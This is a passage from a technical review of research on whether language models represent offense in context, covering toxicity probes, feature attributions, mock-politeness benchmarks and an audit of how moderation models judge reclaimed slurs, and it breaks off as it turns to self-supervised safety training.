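PONOS stands for "proportion of negative observed sentiments." If three of five replies to a comment are negative, its PONOS is 0.6, and Berezin and colleagues count a comment as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. They applied this measure to about 400,000 posts and 16 million comments from r/BlackPeopleTwitter, a Reddit community where standard classifiers often mistake ordinary dialect for abuse. Their best model generated likely replies to a comment and counted the negative ones. It had an F1 score of 0.69, compared with about 0.33 for Perspective.

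This comparison favors their model because they trained it on this community and used replies to define the correct answer. Without that training, the same method scored only 0.27. The trained model probably learned something about local norms, but the result does not show that it would recognize offense between two particular people.

Replies are also an imperfect sign of offense. People reply negatively to sad news, and someone who is deeply hurt may not reply at all. Banter is a particular problem because the proper reply to a friendly insult is often another insult, which a program could easily count as negative. The posts also come from one community, so the dataset covers only the range of situations found in that community's threads.

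The 16 million comments could still help with a crossed test, because many short remarks must occur more than once. A researcher could look for the same rude phrase in threads where people welcomed it and in threads where they objected, have people read those threads, and use the clearest examples. The situations would be real, but they would differ in many ways at once.

### Which results would support which hypothesis

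| Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Large word effect and little context effect, even after training on crossed examples | The signal follows lexical cues |
| Little context effect in the ordinary toxicity direction, but a human-like pattern after training on crossed examples | The model encodes the situation, but the usual direction mostly misses it |
| Context effect no closer to people's than a bag-of-words classifier's | The signal may only track pleasant and unpleasant words |
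| Context effect for rude remarks only | The signal handles banter but not condescension |
| Human-like pattern on new stories, clearly better than the baselines | The signal follows offense in context |
| The same pattern, and changing the direction changes how the model thinks the listener feels | The model also uses that signal |

A good concept of offense can have a nonzero word effect, since some people object to taboo language no matter who uses it. The test should therefore compare the model's word and context effects with those in human ratings of the same stories.

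## What the internal concept responds to

No published study appears to have examined how a model's internals respond to banter, mock politeness or reclaimed slurs while keeping the words the same. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* covers a similar subject, but it trains and evaluates comprehension and doesn't examine activations. The evidence about the internal concept is therefore indirect and comes from studies of toxicity scores, harmful requests and slang. Most of it suggests that the signal researchers usually extract follows wording closely. It is weaker evidence about what else the models represent, because some of these studies used examples that would have produced a word-based signal from almost any model.

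### Which kinds of toxicity models encode best

In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared what more than 20 models encode about toxicity with what those models write. They used about 22,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts and averaged each model's activations over all the tokens at each layer. They trained linear probes on these averages to predict Perspective's scores for six attributes: general toxicity, profanity, insult, sexually explicit language, identity attack and threat. They measured how strongly a layer encodes an attribute by the correlation between the probe's predictions and Perspective's scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions and scores rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

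Some attributes depend on single words more than others. To measure this, Waldis and colleagues had Perspective score each word of a text separately:

*word sensitivity = score of the most toxic word − score of the whole text*

Suppose "damn" scores 0.70 for profanity and "This damn printer is jammed again" scores 0.45. The word sensitivity is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25, because the harmless words around "damn" lower the sentence's score. Suppose "I know where your children go to school" scores 0.40 for threat, while its highest-scoring word scores 0.05. The word sensitivity is 0.05 − 0.40 = −0.35, because the threat comes from the words in combination. These scores are invented, but the real averages were also positive for profanity, as well as for sexually explicit language and general toxicity, and near or below zero for threats, insults and identity attacks.

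This measure describes Perspective, not the language models. A negative value shows only that Perspective's score depended on several words together. Because Perspective receives only the text, even its scores for threats do not depend on the kind of context that matters for offense.

In six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between the probes' predictions and Perspective's scores for the prompt's toxicity reached 0.83, averaged over the attributes. The probes therefore accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in the scores. The correlation was higher for attributes that depend on single words and lower for threats. It peaked in the first third of the layers and then declined. The peak came especially early for sexually explicit language and somewhat later, around layer 7, for identity attacks.

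In 2024, Lee and colleagues located toxicity in GPT-2's later layers by comparing directions with the words in its vocabulary. Waldis and colleagues suggest that the early layers compute how toxic a text is and the later ones turn the result into words. Both results could be right, since the two groups measured different things.

The early peak fits the lexical hypothesis, because early layers have had little chance to combine a word with its surroundings. The way the probes read the activations strengthens this interpretation. A linear probe applied to an average gives the same result as averaging its scores for the separate tokens:

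*w · (average activation) = average of (w · activation) over the tokens*

Before the first layer, each token's list of numbers depends only on the token, so a probe there would just count words. After one layer, it would still do little more than that. Waldis and colleagues found about as much information about toxicity at layer 1 as at layer 23, so much of what Perspective scores as toxicity seems to be detectable from little more than word counts. The correlation did rise over the few layers after layer 1, so combining words helps somewhat.

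The decline in later layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging over all the tokens would dilute any conclusion that appears only near the end of the text, such as that an insult was friendly. Low threat scores might explain the result for threats. They averaged only 0.04, compared with 0.19 for general toxicity, so the probes had few strong examples to learn from. Correlations also tend to be lower when most of the scores are nearly the same.

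### Whether models use what they encode

Waldis and colleagues also had the models continue each prompt 25 times and recorded the highest toxicity score among the continuations. Among twelve models, those that encoded the prompt's toxicity more strongly wrote less toxic text, with a correlation as strong as −0.89 for toxic prompts.

Six of the twelve models were base models, trained only to predict text. The other six were the same models after further training to follow instructions. This instruction tuning both strengthened the encoding of the prompt's toxicity and cut the average toxicity score on toxic prompts from 0.62 to 0.33. The correlation could therefore come largely from this difference in training.

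To test for causation, the researchers made one base model, OLMo, skip each layer from 2 to 10, one at a time. The toxicity of its output rose by an average of 2 points out of 100, and by 6.2 points when it skipped layer 7. They concluded that information about a prompt's toxicity helps a model write less toxic text. That is plausible, but skipping a layer removes everything the layer does. They also did not skip any of the later layers, where the encoding is weaker, so skipping any layer may cause some of the rise.

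Skipping a layer raised profanity by as much as 16 points but raised threats only slightly. If Waldis and colleagues are right about the cause, the information that holds back toxic output is mainly about explicit words. A model could then avoid answering a swear word with a swear word but still join in when contempt is worded politely.

### Two features for rude words

A probe's accuracy doesn't reveal which parts of the model produce its score. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, developed a way to find out, which they call concept-targeted attribution. They replace each of the model's perceptrons with a transcoder, a network that reproduces the perceptron's output as a sum of sparse features. The probe's score is a dot product with its direction *d*, so each feature's direct contribution is simple to calculate:

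*contribution = strength of the feature × (d · direction of the feature)*

A feature with a strength of 20 and a dot product of 0.5 would add 10 to the score. The method also traces indirect effects, where one feature activates another in a later layer. It keeps the most influential features and the links between them as a graph.

Researchers normally build such graphs to explain why a model chose its next word. Palit and colleagues built one graph for the next word and another for the toxicity score, using the same prompts. To show why the two might differ, they give the example of a harassment report that quotes an abusive message and then mentions "the platform." The model may continue with the harmless word "removed" even though it has encoded the abuse.

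In Google's Gemma-2-2B, two features in the first layer carried most of the toxicity signal. One responds to derogatory language about people's mental capacity and rationality, and the other to strong expletives and slurs. Each was active in about half of the prompts. When either was active, the predicted score shifted by more than 17 points, which was often large enough to change the probe's classification.

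"Idiot" is a derogatory word about mental capacity. A first-layer feature follows only one round of attention, so it can reflect very little of a story about a friend and her locked car. It would probably respond almost equally to "You idiot" whether it was said at the car or at the ticket machine, though Palit and colleagues did not test anything like this.

The evidence for these two features has gaps. The 17-point shift comes from a statistical model that predicted the scores of 100 prompts from the features present in each, not from removing the two features. The description of the expletive feature is incomplete at best. Film reviews rarely contain many slurs, yet the feature appeared for 87 of 100 of them, with almost the same strength in favorable and unfavorable ones. Palit and colleagues report the pair only for Gemma, although they also studied Meta's Llama-3.2-1B.

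But the same word-based prediction worked poorly for sentiment in film reviews, probably because whether a critic liked a film often depends on negation and metaphor. For toxicity, the predicted and actual scores had a rank correlation above 0.66 at every layer and as high as 0.86. So Gemma's toxicity probe seems to depend on individual words more than a probe has to.

### Removing the probe's features

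Palit and colleagues then removed groups of features and recorded the average toxicity score and how often the model's most likely next word changed:

| Features removed | Gemma: score (102.5 before) | Gemma: next word changed | Llama: score (0.43 before) | Llama: next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the toxicity graph | 41.3 | 0% | −0.10 | 0% |
| Only in the next-word graph | 101.8 | 100% | 0.43 | 100% |
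| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 0.67 | 78% |

Removing about 190 features that appeared only in Gemma's toxicity graph cut the score by more than half but never changed the next word. Palit and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a model uses separable circuits to recognize a concept and to choose its words. Similarly, Tiwari and colleagues found that many of the features behind a truth probe had little effect on the model's answers.

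The way the researchers chose the features partly explains this result. A feature counts as "only in the toxicity graph" if it was not influential enough to enter the next-word graph, so removing it should have little effect on the next word. The result still isn't trivial, since many small influences could have added up, but it doesn't show that toxicity has no effect on what the model writes. Features in both graphs affected both the score and the next word, and removing them changed Gemma's next word 38 percent of the time. The test also covers only one word, while recognizing an insult might affect the tone of a whole reply.

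In Llama, removing the shared features raised the toxicity score instead of lowering it. The separation between the other two groups held in both models, but the shared features evidently work differently in each.

### What the training pairs leave out

The toxicity probe's direction came from ParaDetox, a public collection of toxic sentences paired with detoxified versions. Palit and colleagues took the mean difference. When sentences come in pairs, this equals the average difference within a pair:

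*toxic average − detoxified average = average of (toxic sentence − its detoxified version)*

Anything that both versions share, including the topic, cancels out. Palit and colleagues see this as an advantage because the probe cannot rely on topical keywords. They argue that it must instead detect the intent to harm.

But the rude words do not cancel. Suppose one pair is "Where is the damn bus?" and "Where is the bus?" The speaker, listener and delay are the same in both, and nobody intends harm. The only difference is the word "damn." If most pairs are like this, the direction will represent rude wording no matter how well the model understands hostility.

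ParaDetox probably does contain many such pairs. Two of its creators, Daryna Dementieva and Daniil Moskovskiy, later organized the detoxification task that defined toxic sentences by their vulgar or profane words. Some rewrites may also remove contempt, as when "only an idiot would believe that" becomes "I don't believe that," so the direction might include a little hostility. Overall, though, the pairs favor a lexical result so strongly that finding two features for rude words is better evidence about this probe than about Gemma.

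A crossed test supplies the opposite kind of pair, in which the words cancel and any effect of the situation remains.

### High scores before any learning

A probe can be accurate because of the words in the prompts, even when the model has learned nothing. Researchers tracked directions for harmful requests through 39 saved versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B, from its random weights before training to the finished chatbot. Each direction was the mean difference between harmful prompts from one of seven categories, including hate speech and discrimination, and ordinary harmless instructions.

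Each direction was scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. Near the start of training, the score was already about 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

An untrained model cannot have a concept of harm, so the directions probably detected words common in harmful prompts. When the researchers rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, the early scores fell to roughly 0.6 to 0.8 in some categories. In others, such as violence, they stayed near the maximum even at initialization, so the rewritten prompts must still have contained other clues.

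In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) identified wording as one of those clues. They trained probes to detect malicious requests in models with up to 72 billion parameters. On held-out prompts from the same collections, the probes were more than 98 percent accurate, but simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95 percent.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread." The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 percent of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, that rose to between 83 and 100 percent. The probes had evidently learned to detect phrasing, because they still flagged most requests after the harmful part was replaced. They also responded to alarming words, flagging 40 to 80 percent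 of harmless prompts that contained them.

A signal for offense could have the same fault. Abusive comments online may often be short, addressed to "you" and full of exclamation marks, so a direction trained on them might respond to that form rather than to insulting words or hostile situations. Putting the same remark in two situations removes this clue too, because the remark's form stays the same.

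The Olmo researchers reused Wang and colleagues' matched prompts, which pair harmful requests with harmless ones of the same structure. The untrained model scored close to 0.5 on these, and the score rose during training. So the model learned something about harm beyond vocabulary and form. This learning wasn't visible on the ordinary test because the score there was high from the beginning.

Olmo's directions partly reflect the difference between harmful requests and offensive remarks. The hate speech direction stayed further from the general harm direction than the violence direction did, although it moved somewhat closer when the developers trained the model to follow instructions. A safety method that relies on a general harm direction may therefore be less sensitive to offense than to requests for help with violence.

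### How the training text affects the concept

Developers often filter toxic text out of the data that a model learns from. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this can leave the model with a blurred concept of toxicity. They drew partly on Lee and colleagues' finding that preference training, which rewards a model for better answers, bypasses the components that produce toxic text without removing them. Li and colleagues reasoned that if later training cannot remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, it may be better for the model to represent that knowledge clearly.

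They measure blurring by how much a feature's direction overlaps with any other. If *v* is a direction of length 1, then:

*entanglement of feature i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| among all other features j*

An entanglement of 0 means that a feature's direction doesn't overlap with any other feature's. A value near 1 means that it lies almost along the same line as another's, so changing one feature also changes the other. Some overlap is unavoidable when a model has more features than dimensions. Li and colleagues trained a toy model with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, for which even the best arrangement has an average entanglement of 0.43. Features that were rare in the training data overlapped more with others, and the overlap fell sharply as the researchers added examples.

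They then trained versions of Olmo-1B on filtered web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. In the version with 25 percent 4chan text, probes separated ToxiGen's toxic statements from its benign ones more accurately. The average gain was small, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points. More attention heads, the separate units within each attention step, also yielded especially accurate probes, which may be the more useful change.

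The gain is unlikely to come only from a larger vocabulary of swear words, because most of ToxiGen's toxic statements are implicit. But the added text also seems to have strengthened the link with explicit words. Li and colleagues trained probes on Jigsaw's comments and looked for the 50 tokens closest to each model's best direction. About six of these were toxic words in the clean model, compared with about 11 in the 4chan model. The researchers held the amount of clean text constant, so the 4chan model trained on more text overall, and the extra text could account for some of its advantage.

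The concept also became easier to use for steering. Olmo-1B trained with 10 percent 4chan text wrote more toxic text by default, averaging 49.5 out of 100 on ToxiGen prompts compared with 41.4 for the clean model. Weak steering away from toxicity lowered its score to 16.3 and the clean model's to 36.3. These scores came from Perspective, so they may mean that steering removed rude words more reliably than contempt.

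If models represent rare concepts less distinctly, a model that has seen little banter might represent it almost the same way as abuse. Training on more text from 4chan would probably not help much to separate the two, because anonymous posters rarely know one another and a reader usually cannot tell whether an insult hurt anyone. Dialogue from novels, scripts and group chats seems more promising, since it often shows both the speakers' relationship and the reply.

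### Evidence that models represent more than words

The best evidence against a purely lexical account comes from slang. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, collected sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian around words with both a literal and a slang meaning. In one sentence, "fire" means the blaze that destroyed part of London, and in another it is slang praise for a film. They recorded the sparse features active at the word in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned model. A feature that responded only to the word "fire" would respond the same way in both sentences.

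Many features distinguished slang from literal uses, though none did it well alone. One feature at layer 20 was active at 24 percent of the slang tokens. Of the tokens that activated it, 97 percent were slang, compared with about 41 percent of all tokens in the sample.

However, this figure pools many words, so a feature that responds to just one word, which people mostly use as slang, would also look selective. The results across languages are harder to explain this way. Kialy and colleagues ranked the features by how much more often they were active for slang, and at layer 20, ten features were in the top hundred for all three languages. When they shuffled the labels 10,000 times, the overlap averaged less than one feature and never exceeded seven.

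The shared features also pointed in more similar directions at layer 20, where they were 7.8 times as similar to one another as to random features, than at layer 9, where they were 4.3 times as similar. This fits the idea that deeper layers have a more abstract representation of how someone is speaking. Steering with the shared features made the model's writing more or less formal in all three languages and in six others that the researchers had not used to find the features. So the model seems to use this information as well as encode it.

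A crossed test would be harder for offense than for "fire." "Fire" means something different in each of the two sentences, and nearby words often make the meaning clear, as "movie" does in "That movie was straight fire." "Idiot" means the same thing in banter as in an insult, and only the speaker's attitude toward the listener differs. Reclaimed slurs could be closer to slang, but only if Jeshion is right that they acquire a second meaning.

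Implicit hate is another test because it contains fewer slurs for a lexical signal to detect. *HatePrototypes* (2025) classifies messages by comparing them with prototypes, or typical representations of each class. It reports that, in two families of models, prototypes made from explicit hate also work for implicit hate, and vice versa. A signal that responded only to slurs should not transfer this way. But developers had optimized some of the models for hate detection or safety moderation, and both kinds of message may name the same targeted groups. The result therefore makes a shared concept of hate more likely but does not show that ordinary chatbots have one.

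Waldis and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared base and instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning strengthened the encoding of a prompt's toxicity most for threats and insults, the kinds of toxicity that depend less on single words, and it mainly changed the later layers. A study of base models could therefore underestimate how well the chatbots people use encode threats and insults.

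Most of these models are also small, with 1 and 2 billion parameters in Palit and colleagues' study, 1 billion in Li and colleagues', and 9 billion in the slang study. Today's leading chatbots are far more capable, and some of that ability probably involves better representations of how people relate to one another. Wang and colleagues' results show that a poorly trained probe can fail even on a larger model. One of their probes on Llama-3.1-70B was 99.4 percent accurate on familiar data but detected only 0.5 percent of the malicious requests in a new collection. The probe failed, but the model may still have represented the difference between those requests and harmless ones in a form that the probe's training did not require it to learn.

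## How models judge mock rudeness and reclaimed slurs when asked

Researchers can also ask a model whether a remark is an insult. Its answer is separate evidence from a probe's reading, and either one can indicate an insult when the other does not.

A linear probe computes one weighted sum of one layer's activations, whereas a model's answer depends on every layer and, if the model reasons in writing first, on many passes through all of them. In Sadhu and colleagues' test of rule violations, success depended on such reasoning. A model could therefore work out in writing that the man at the car is teasing his friend, even though its toxicity signal rose at "idiot" and stayed high. Conversely, the probe in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* often recovered the right answer when the model had just given a wrong one.

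If a model judges the same words differently in two situations, and its judgments match people's, its activations must have contained information about the situation, though not necessarily along the toxicity direction. A wrong answer does not prove that the information was missing. The model may have encoded the situation without using it, or its developers may have trained it to be cautious about anything that looks like an insult.

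Asking "Is this sincere or mock politeness?" also gives the model a hint that it would not get in an ordinary conversation.

### Polite insults

In *The Mask of Civility*, Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026) asked six models to sort 100 short Chinese dialogues into politeness, impoliteness and mock politeness. About 60 dialogues came from sources such as television dramas and interviews, and a language model wrote the rest. In one of the invented dialogues, a man arrives late at a barbecue restaurant and apologizes for the traffic. Someone replies that such a busy man does the restaurant a great honor by coming.

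Each model received four versions of the prompt. One contained only the task, one added an example of each class, one added definitions, and one added both. The scores are percentages of dialogues classified correctly:

| Model | Task only | Examples | Definitions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81 | 70 | 78 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 86 | 86 | 85 | 87 |
| Qwen-Max | 72 | 81 | 79 | 83 |
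| Qwen-Turbo | 78 | 87 | 78 | 87 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 86 | 81 | 91 | 86 |
| Kimi-K2 | 82 | 78 | 85 | 88 |

With 100 items, a score near 80 has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so many of these differences could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that definitions generally help, but definitions alone raised three scores, lowered two and left one unchanged. Definitions and examples together raised five scores and lowered none. The researchers also conclude that Chinese models outperform American ones at this task, but GPT-5.1 was the only American model they tested, and it beat both Qwen models when the prompt contained only the task.

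The worst result was GPT-5.1's 70 percent when given examples, and the examples may be part of the reason. The example of plain impoliteness came from a costume drama, and the prompt described its context as sarcasm, which many people would consider closer to mock politeness.

Kimi-K2 identified open impoliteness reliably under every prompt. When the prompt gave no definitions, it mistook mock politeness for real politeness, apparently in 8 to 10 of the 100 dialogues. If about a third of the dialogues were mock polite, it missed between a quarter and a third of those. A model following lexical cues would make this error.

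The dataset has no class for banter, so it covers only three of the four combinations of polite or rude wording with friendly or hostile intent. A model that took all rude words at face value would not score any lower for it. The dataset may also mislabel some teasing. If the people at the barbecue restaurant are close friends, the remark about the busy man could be affectionate, but the dataset has no label for that.

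*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* uses a larger benchmark and tests current models. Its 1,592 questions are about scenes from the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*, and the correct answers come from a commentator's close reading of individual lines. In one scene, a consort congratulates a newly pregnant rival on being "truly blessed" to conceive within days. Everyone in the hall knows that the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the compliment suggests that the child isn't his. The Empress understands this, but another consort takes the remark as sincere praise.

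The benchmark asks four kinds of question. Models choose the speaker's real intent from four options, choose what a named listener privately concludes from four options, describe every listener's reaction in their own words, and classify the remark as polite, mock polite or openly rude. Here are some of the scores on the public questions:

| Model | Speaker's intent | One listener's conclusion | All reactions, in free text | Politeness class |
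|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.2 | 79.6 | 58.4 | 89.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.5 | 78.8 | 53.3 | 89.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.4 | 67.9 | 53.4 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 51.7 | 49.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | 51.0 | 50.4 | 39.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 32.1 |

Guessing would score about 25 on the first two tasks and 33 on the last, so Qwen3-8B did no better than guessing at classifying politeness. GPT-6 Astra was right about nine times in ten, compared with about six in ten for GPT-5. Results from GPT-4o or GPT-5 are therefore a poor guide to what the best current models can do on these tasks.

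Listeners are the ones who take offense, so the questions about them are the most relevant. The free-text scores look low partly because that task is harder to score well on. The model has no options to choose from, and another language model compares its description with a reference and gives zero, one or two points for each listener. When GPT-6 Astra could choose from four options, it picked the right conclusion for a listener 80 percent of the time. It often recognizes how a remark affects someone, even if it describes the effect less accurately.

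It is less clear how much the models rely on the scene they are given. On a separate set of questions, adding the full scene raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma-4-31B only from 62.0 to 65.7 percent and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 44.0 to 40.7 percent. Leaving out the descriptions of the characters barely mattered. One reason may be that the models already know the drama. When the researchers renamed the characters but kept the dialogue and relationships, Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy fell from 67.9 to 58.2 percent. Other models trained on text about the drama may have a similar advantage, which they would lack when judging private messages between strangers.

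A definition of mock politeness lowered the scores of all three models given it by 4.6 to 15.8 points. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but the definitions and tasks differed. The definition used here described polite words as hiding an attack that listeners usually understand. A model that assumed this about every remark would misjudge the sincere praise the consort hears.

More reasoning did not reliably help either. DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall score rose from 58.4 to 68.4 with maximum reasoning effort, but Qwen3.8-Max did best with reasoning turned off.

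### Sarcasm, jokes and the missing test of banter

Even cheap models can now score close to the maximum on simpler sarcasm. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026), 59 models sorted 1,000 posts about academic research into five categories, including praise, critique and sarcasm. The best low-cost models agreed with the reference labels on 97 to 99 percent of posts. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, agreed on only 4 percent of the hardest sarcastic posts.

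These figures are weak evidence about how people read sarcasm. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and Haman kept a post only if those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 all agreed on its label, which removed the ambiguous ones. Sarcasm that a model writes on request is also probably more obvious than sarcasm between colleagues.

Wen and Tian (2025), in *Understanding ironic utterances*, compared ChatGPT-4o with people on several kinds of irony. Both perfectly understood situational irony, such as a fire station burning down, but verbal irony, where speakers mean something other than what they say, caused significant difficulty. Wen and Tian conclude that the model mainly relied on whether a remark was plainly untrue and on what it could infer about the relationship between the people. These are also the two main ingredients of Leech's account of banter. However, the result concerns an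 older model, and a model's answers are indirect evidence of how it reached them.

*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) reports that models were more tolerant of jokes about sex or wealth when the person responding belonged to the targeted group, but remained sensitive to jokes about race no matter who spoke or listened. In Chance and colleagues' survey, by contrast, people's judgments of the n-word depended heavily on the author's group. The two results don't strictly conflict, because a joke about race need not contain a slur. The models' sensitivity to jokes about race could come from training that makes them cautious about race in general, in which case their answers would be weak evidence of whether they understand the jokes.

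No published test appears to compare how current frontier models judge the same words in banter between friends and in other contexts. Good scores on mock politeness don't show that a model can recognize banter, which requires reading words as less hostile than they sound, not more. A model that has learned to look for hidden hostility might read it into an affectionate insult.

### Choosing polite words

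Models' writing also provides evidence of what they have learned about politeness. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, repeated with models an experiment that Yoon and colleagues ran with people in 2020. One character asks another for an opinion on something like a presentation. The second character's true opinion is rated from zero to three hearts, and this character aims to be informative, kind, or both. The character answers by completing "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible," "bad," "good" or "amazing."

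People who disliked a performance but wanted to be honest and kind tended to say that it "wasn't terrible." Llama 3.3 70B did the same. Across all the scenarios, GPT-4o's choices had a correlation of 0.75 with people's, and open models with at least 70 billion parameters had correlations between 0.65 and 0.73. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which often failed to do the task at all, had a correlation of only 0.11. Size was not the only factor, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation was 0.41.

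The base version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.65, almost the same as the version trained to follow instructions, which scored 0.66. Models can apparently learn this kind of politeness from ordinary text, without developers training them to be considerate.

The models still differed from people in some ways. People's choices were spread over several options, while a model nearly always gave the same one. The models also sometimes softened bad news when the speaker's only aim was to be informative. When both groups wrote their own replies, models kept hedging and phrasing things indirectly even about performances they were supposed to have loved, whereas people did this less and expressed more warmth. Zhao and Hawkins worry that a listener could mistake hedged praise for criticism. Human raters still preferred the models' replies in 66 percent of comparisons. The researchers suspect that raters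 may have ignored the speaker's aim and picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

The experiment shows that a large model can adapt its wording to a speaker's opinion and aims, but choosing kind words is a different skill from recognizing when someone means rude words kindly. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of a relationship. The speaker was a friend in some prompts and a critic in others, but race, gender, city and experience changed too, and these personas had no real effect on the results. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may hedge less.

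### An audit of reclaimed slurs

The answers are much worse for reclaimed slurs, though the models are also old. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems and Perspective API on the 300 posts that Chance and colleagues' community annotators had judged. The eight systems are four moderation models and their general-purpose counterparts: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation and GPT-4o, Meta's LlamaGuard 3 and Llama 3.1 8B, Google's ShieldGemma and Gemma 2 9B, and AllenAI's WildGuard and WildLlama 7B.

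The task was to say whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory. Several systems can't answer that question, so Chance and Chang converted their outputs:

| System | Output | Counted as "derogatory" |
|---|---|---|
| The four general-purpose models and Omni-Moderation | A label and a written reason | The label "derogatory" |
| LlamaGuard 3 | Safe or unsafe, with a category of hazard | Unsafe |
| WildGuard | Whether a request to a chatbot is harmful | Harmful |
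| ShieldGemma | Probability that a text breaks a written policy | Above 0.5 |
| Perspective API | Score for identity attack | Threshold of 0.7 |

They compared the results with the annotators' majority vote using Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

WildGuard's results show why correcting for chance matters. It flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, about 96 percent of all posts. Annotators considered about 41 percent derogatory, so the two would agree on roughly 42 percent by chance. They agreed on 37 percent, which gives a kappa of (0.37 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ −0.09. Agreement was below chance because annotators considered all of the few posts WildGuard didn't flag derogatory.

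Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Moderation systems were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose models. A program that called every post reclaimed would have been right about 59 percent of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, after receiving extra instructions.

The models agreed most with the annotators' majority vote on the b-word and least on the n-word, where every kappa was negative except Llama 3.1's, at 0.04. With 100 posts per slur, random variation could easily move kappa by 0.1, so a slightly negative value is hard to distinguish from zero. Chance and Chang suggest that models may best recognize reclaimed language that dominant groups also use, but say their results cannot establish the cause. Disagreement among the annotators may also contribute. They disagreed most about the n-word and least about the b-word, and a majority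 vote is a less reliable standard when annotators barely agree.

The binary labels also introduce some errors. The audit counted every use that annotators had not called reclaimed as derogatory. That would include the posts about cigarettes, so a model that correctly saw no insult in them would be marked wrong. WildGuard's developers built it mainly to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Its result is a good reason not to use it to moderate social media, but weak evidence of whether the underlying model can tell reclaimed uses from derogatory ones.

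LlamaGuard 3's errors are harder to excuse, since its written policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of sensitive personal characteristics, a definition that would normally exclude reclaimed slurs. It still flagged reclaimed uses of the f-word and n-word at high rates, usually as hate. Omni-Moderation also made the opposite mistake, giving many derogatory b-word posts a hate score near zero.

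### What the added definitions changed

Chance and Chang reran the models that accept instructions, this time with definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" in the prompt, and looked for the words most characteristic of the models' written reasons. Without definitions, models had described the b-word as "affectionately" used or "playful," and had connected the f-word with LGBTQ identity. With definitions, they wrote about "identity," "pride" and "camaraderie" for all three slurs, all words from the prompt. The models repeated the criteria whichever way they decided, and "reclamatory," also from the prompt, became one of the two most characteristic words in their reasons for calling a slur *derogatory*.

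The decisions changed less consistently. Most of Gemma 2's changes corrected mistakes, while most of Llama 3.1's and WildLlama's introduced new ones. F1 for recognizing reclaimed use rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma. These gains are sizeable, but a system can raise its F1 by labeling more posts "reclaimed". A system that gave every post that label would find all the reclaimed posts and be right 59 percent of the time, for an F1 of 2 × 0.59 × 1 / (0.59 + 1) ≈ 0.74.

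When Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Most of this improvement seems to come from flagging less of everything, which helps a system that flags too much even if it gets no better at telling reclaimed posts from derogatory ones. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two falls were nearly equal (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word, the probability fell more for derogatory posts. The amended system would also miss more real abuse.

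Besides changing the definitions, the second prompt for the general-purpose models told them to assume that the author belonged to the group that had reclaimed the slur. The annotators had made the same assumption, but the first prompt didn't mention it. Some of the first round's disagreement may therefore have arisen because the models didn't know the author's group. Some of the later improvement may come from learning it rather than from the definitions. Running the prompt with only the author's group added would separate the two effects.

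Kialy and colleagues found features for slang in Gemma 2 9B, and Chance and Chang asked the same model about reclaimed slurs, so its answers can be roughly compared with its internal signals. Without definitions, it was among the weakest systems, but the longer prompt corrected more of its errors than it introduced. The model may have encoded useful information about how the slurs were being used but not applied it until the prompt made it relevant. However, recognizing slang isn't the same as recognizing reclamation, and nobody measured the features and the answers on the same posts.

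Researchers could easily run that experiment on an open model. For each post, they could vary the author's group, record the score along the toxicity direction, and then ask the model whether the post is offensive. If the model's answer changed with the author but the score did not, a filter based on the score would block friendly posts that the same model would label correctly when asked.

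## Training a model on its own judgment of harm

A self-supervised safety method trains a model on its own judgments or internal signals instead of human labels. The main attraction is lower cost. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) note in *Constitutional AI* that training a chatbot on human feedback usually takes tens of thousands of human labels. If a model can already tell harmful text from harmless text, its developers can use that ability in place of the labels, but they will also train the model on its mistakes.

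Researchers have used three kinds of signal, and each depends on some outside judgment:

| Signal | How researchers obtain it | Outside judgment it depends on |
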